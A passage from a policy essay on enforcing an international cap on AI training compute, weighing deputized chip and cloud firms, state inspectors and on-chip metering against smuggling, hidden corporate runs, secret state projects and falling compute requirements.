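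Suppose the violator is a cloud company training its own model. If it owns five million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Google, a run on 60,000 of them would use 1.2 percent of its compute. Its chip suppliers and power company would see only its total chip purchases and power use, so they would not notice the run. Only its own employees could report it.

Catching this violation would take outside inspectors. If they could choose 200 chips at random and see what each was doing, they would have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one that belonged to the run (1 − 0.988²⁰⁰). This assumes that the company could not influence which chips they chose or disguise the run. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also rerun some of a company's declared work to check that the declaration was accurate. The home government would have to punish the company, with fines, personal penalties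 for the managers responsible or the loss of its data-center licences. It might hesitate, as American prosecutors did with HSBC, especially if the company was the country's best hope of leading in AI.

Deputized firms can do least when a government itself breaks the agreement with a secret AI project. It could order domestic suppliers to keep quiet and call the data center a military site. The project might not even violate Trager and colleagues' plan, which excludes military and intelligence systems. If the register listed 500,000 foreign chips and the government could show inspectors only 400,000, it would have to explain the difference. But the register would not include chips the country had made for itself.

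Other governments would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies and defectors. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect great difficulty finding any with fewer than 100. The forbidden run would need about 84 megawatts, so a government would struggle to hide it on one site but might disguise it as ordinary commercial work. Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. In the 1980s Iraq let the IAEA inspect its declared sites while it ran a secret enrichment program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

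Only other states could punish such a project. They could stop chip sales and impose sanctions, and Scher and colleagues would also allow them to disrupt the project if necessary. These measures might deter a small country. If the violator were the United States or China, the other could do little but leave the agreement and resume its own training runs. Fear of that response would be the main deterrent, as it was under New START.

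### Deputies with models of their own

The third case is the most serious flaw in deputization for AI, because so many of the likely deputies are also developers. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, all but Oracle train large models of their own. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Such a company might hide its own training run, overlook a partner's or use its duties as an excuse to turn away a rival. Banks are seldom tempted to hide their own violations, since few of them launder money for themselves.

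Governments could reduce the conflict of interest in several ways. A company's compliance staff could report directly to the national unit, with legal protection against dismissal. Whistleblowers could receive a share of any fine. Confidential reports about customers could go only to the state, so that the company's research division never learned what a rival was training. None of these measures can replace random inspection of the company's own computing jobs, so governments should not deputize a large cloud provider unless it accepts such inspection.

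The companies should also have a limited role in writing the rules. Wagman wants private experts on the panels that judge compliance, and the rules would be worse without people who know how cloud computing works. But the firms with the most expertise also have the most to gain from weak limits. Two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft, though their plan isn't obviously soft on cloud companies, which would face licensing and penalties under it. A sensible compromise would let companies advise the panels without voting on their findings.

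### The American hold on chips, and China's choice

When FATF lists a country, thousands of banks in many countries decide how to react. With chips, the United States would make most of the decisions, because BIS's rules also cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology. It could exempt friendly countries or bargain over the sanction, as it has over chips for the Emirates and China. Trager and colleagues' automatic ban would help only if the United States kept it in force even when that went against its own interests.

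Nobody could credibly use the sanction against the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold lithography machines, processors and memory, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, and all three earn a great deal from American customers. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not solve this either. Its council must approve challenge inspections (visits to suspected secret sites) by consensus, which would seem to let Washington or Beijing block an inspection of its own sites. The two governments would instead rely on their own intelligence and on inspectors at declared facilities.

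China would have good reasons to refuse. Most of the firms reporting on Chinese customers abroad would be American or depend on American chips, and the register would give Washington a detailed picture of China's AI industry. Beijing also distrusts controls inside foreign chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a way to track it or shut it down. The threat of losing American chips also matters less to China as Huawei makes more and better ones.

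China would also have reasons to join. A limit on training runs would at first bind American companies far more, because they own far more compute, though the United States might refuse the limit for that reason. China already enforces FATF's standards and has a vote on them, whereas it has no say in American export controls. Both governments also want to keep dangerous systems from criminals and smaller states. The United States could best induce China to join by dropping its restrictions on sales and rentals, including the new remote-access rule, for Chinese companies that stayed under the common limit. Congress and many security officials would strongly oppose that, since they want to keep China behind, not merely make its training runs smaller.

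### Limits that age faster than reviews

FATF reviews each country every six years. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it will halve nine times between two reviews. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations at one review could be matched at the next with about 2 × 10²³, well below the scheme's reporting threshold. A single advance can also sharply cut the compute needed. Ho and colleagues, whom Scher and colleagues cite, estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

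Lowering the limit every year would work for a while, but suppliers would have to report more and more customers, and eventually ordinary businesses would count as suspects. Scher and colleagues conclude that no tolerable system of checks could last more than a few years unless governments also restricted research. Their treaty would ban work on more efficient training methods and better-performing AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, starting with the roughly 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues count at the leading companies.

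Deputized suppliers could not enforce that ban, because a researcher needs little more than a laptop to write down a new idea. The ban would also seriously harm science, and governments could abuse the power to decide which ideas are dangerous. Without the ban, deputization would only give governments more time, and its value would depend on how they used it.

### Inspectors and chips that check themselves

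Scher and colleagues argue that states should do the checking from the start. The Chinese and American governments will each assume that the other country's companies are hiding chips, so neither will accept those companies' reports as proof. Unlike deputized firms, government inspectors don't earn money from the customers they check. States also have experience with this kind of work. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the IAEA watches nuclear sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras.

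The difficulty is the number of sites to inspect. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Nearly five million H100-equivalents are owned by neither hyperscalers nor Chinese companies. If only a tenth of them were in clusters of 100, inspectors would have to visit about 5,000 more sites, and under Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents there could be many more. Governments may also be reluctant to use their powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed any member to demand a surprise inspection of another since 1997, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

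A chip could instead do some of the checking itself. It could record how much computing it had done, prove roughly where it was, or block its own connection to a very large cluster without a licence. These checks would keep working after a sale and would not depend on customers being honest or companies being conscientious. A cruder method is to connect chips with slow cables, which lets them run trained models but makes training on many chips impractical, although new training methods need less data to be sent between chips.

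Nobody has yet shown that these checks would withstand a determined government. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that simple versions could be ready in months, while versions able to resist a skilled state acting in secret would take two to five years. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress when they published their draft in late 2025. Chipmakers would then need time to put the checks into new chips or retrofit old ones. A remote off switch would also give whoever controlled it power over other countries' hospitals and banks, and hackers would have a strong reason to steal the keys.

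Governments don't have to choose just one method.

| Violation | Deputized firms | State inspectors | Checks in the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Record who bought each chip | Look for missing chips | Show that a chip has moved |
| Front company | Count hours and identify owners | Follow up reports | Confirm the hours |
| Cloud's own run | Little, apart from whistleblowers | Sample jobs at random | Keep a record that the company can't edit |
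| Secret state project | Reveal gaps between sales and declared stocks | Visit suspected sites | Little, if the state can alter its chips |

The methods also make one another cheaper. Inspectors can use sales records to decide where to go, concentrating on the largest sites and leaving thousands of small ones to suppliers. A reliable meter in the chip would let a regulator check a cloud company's report without reading its customers' data. Paying for all three methods would be expensive, and a government that accepted foreign inspectors in its data centers might ask why it still needed to burden small cloud companies. If small companies were exempt, a violator would move to them.

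Governments could start with deputization, since chip sellers and cloud providers already have similar duties under export controls and a register of sales needs no new technology. Scher and colleagues also favor building up in stages, beginning with measures that make each side's activities more visible. Chipmakers should start work on meters before the later stages, because any chip they sell without one will probably stay in use for several years.
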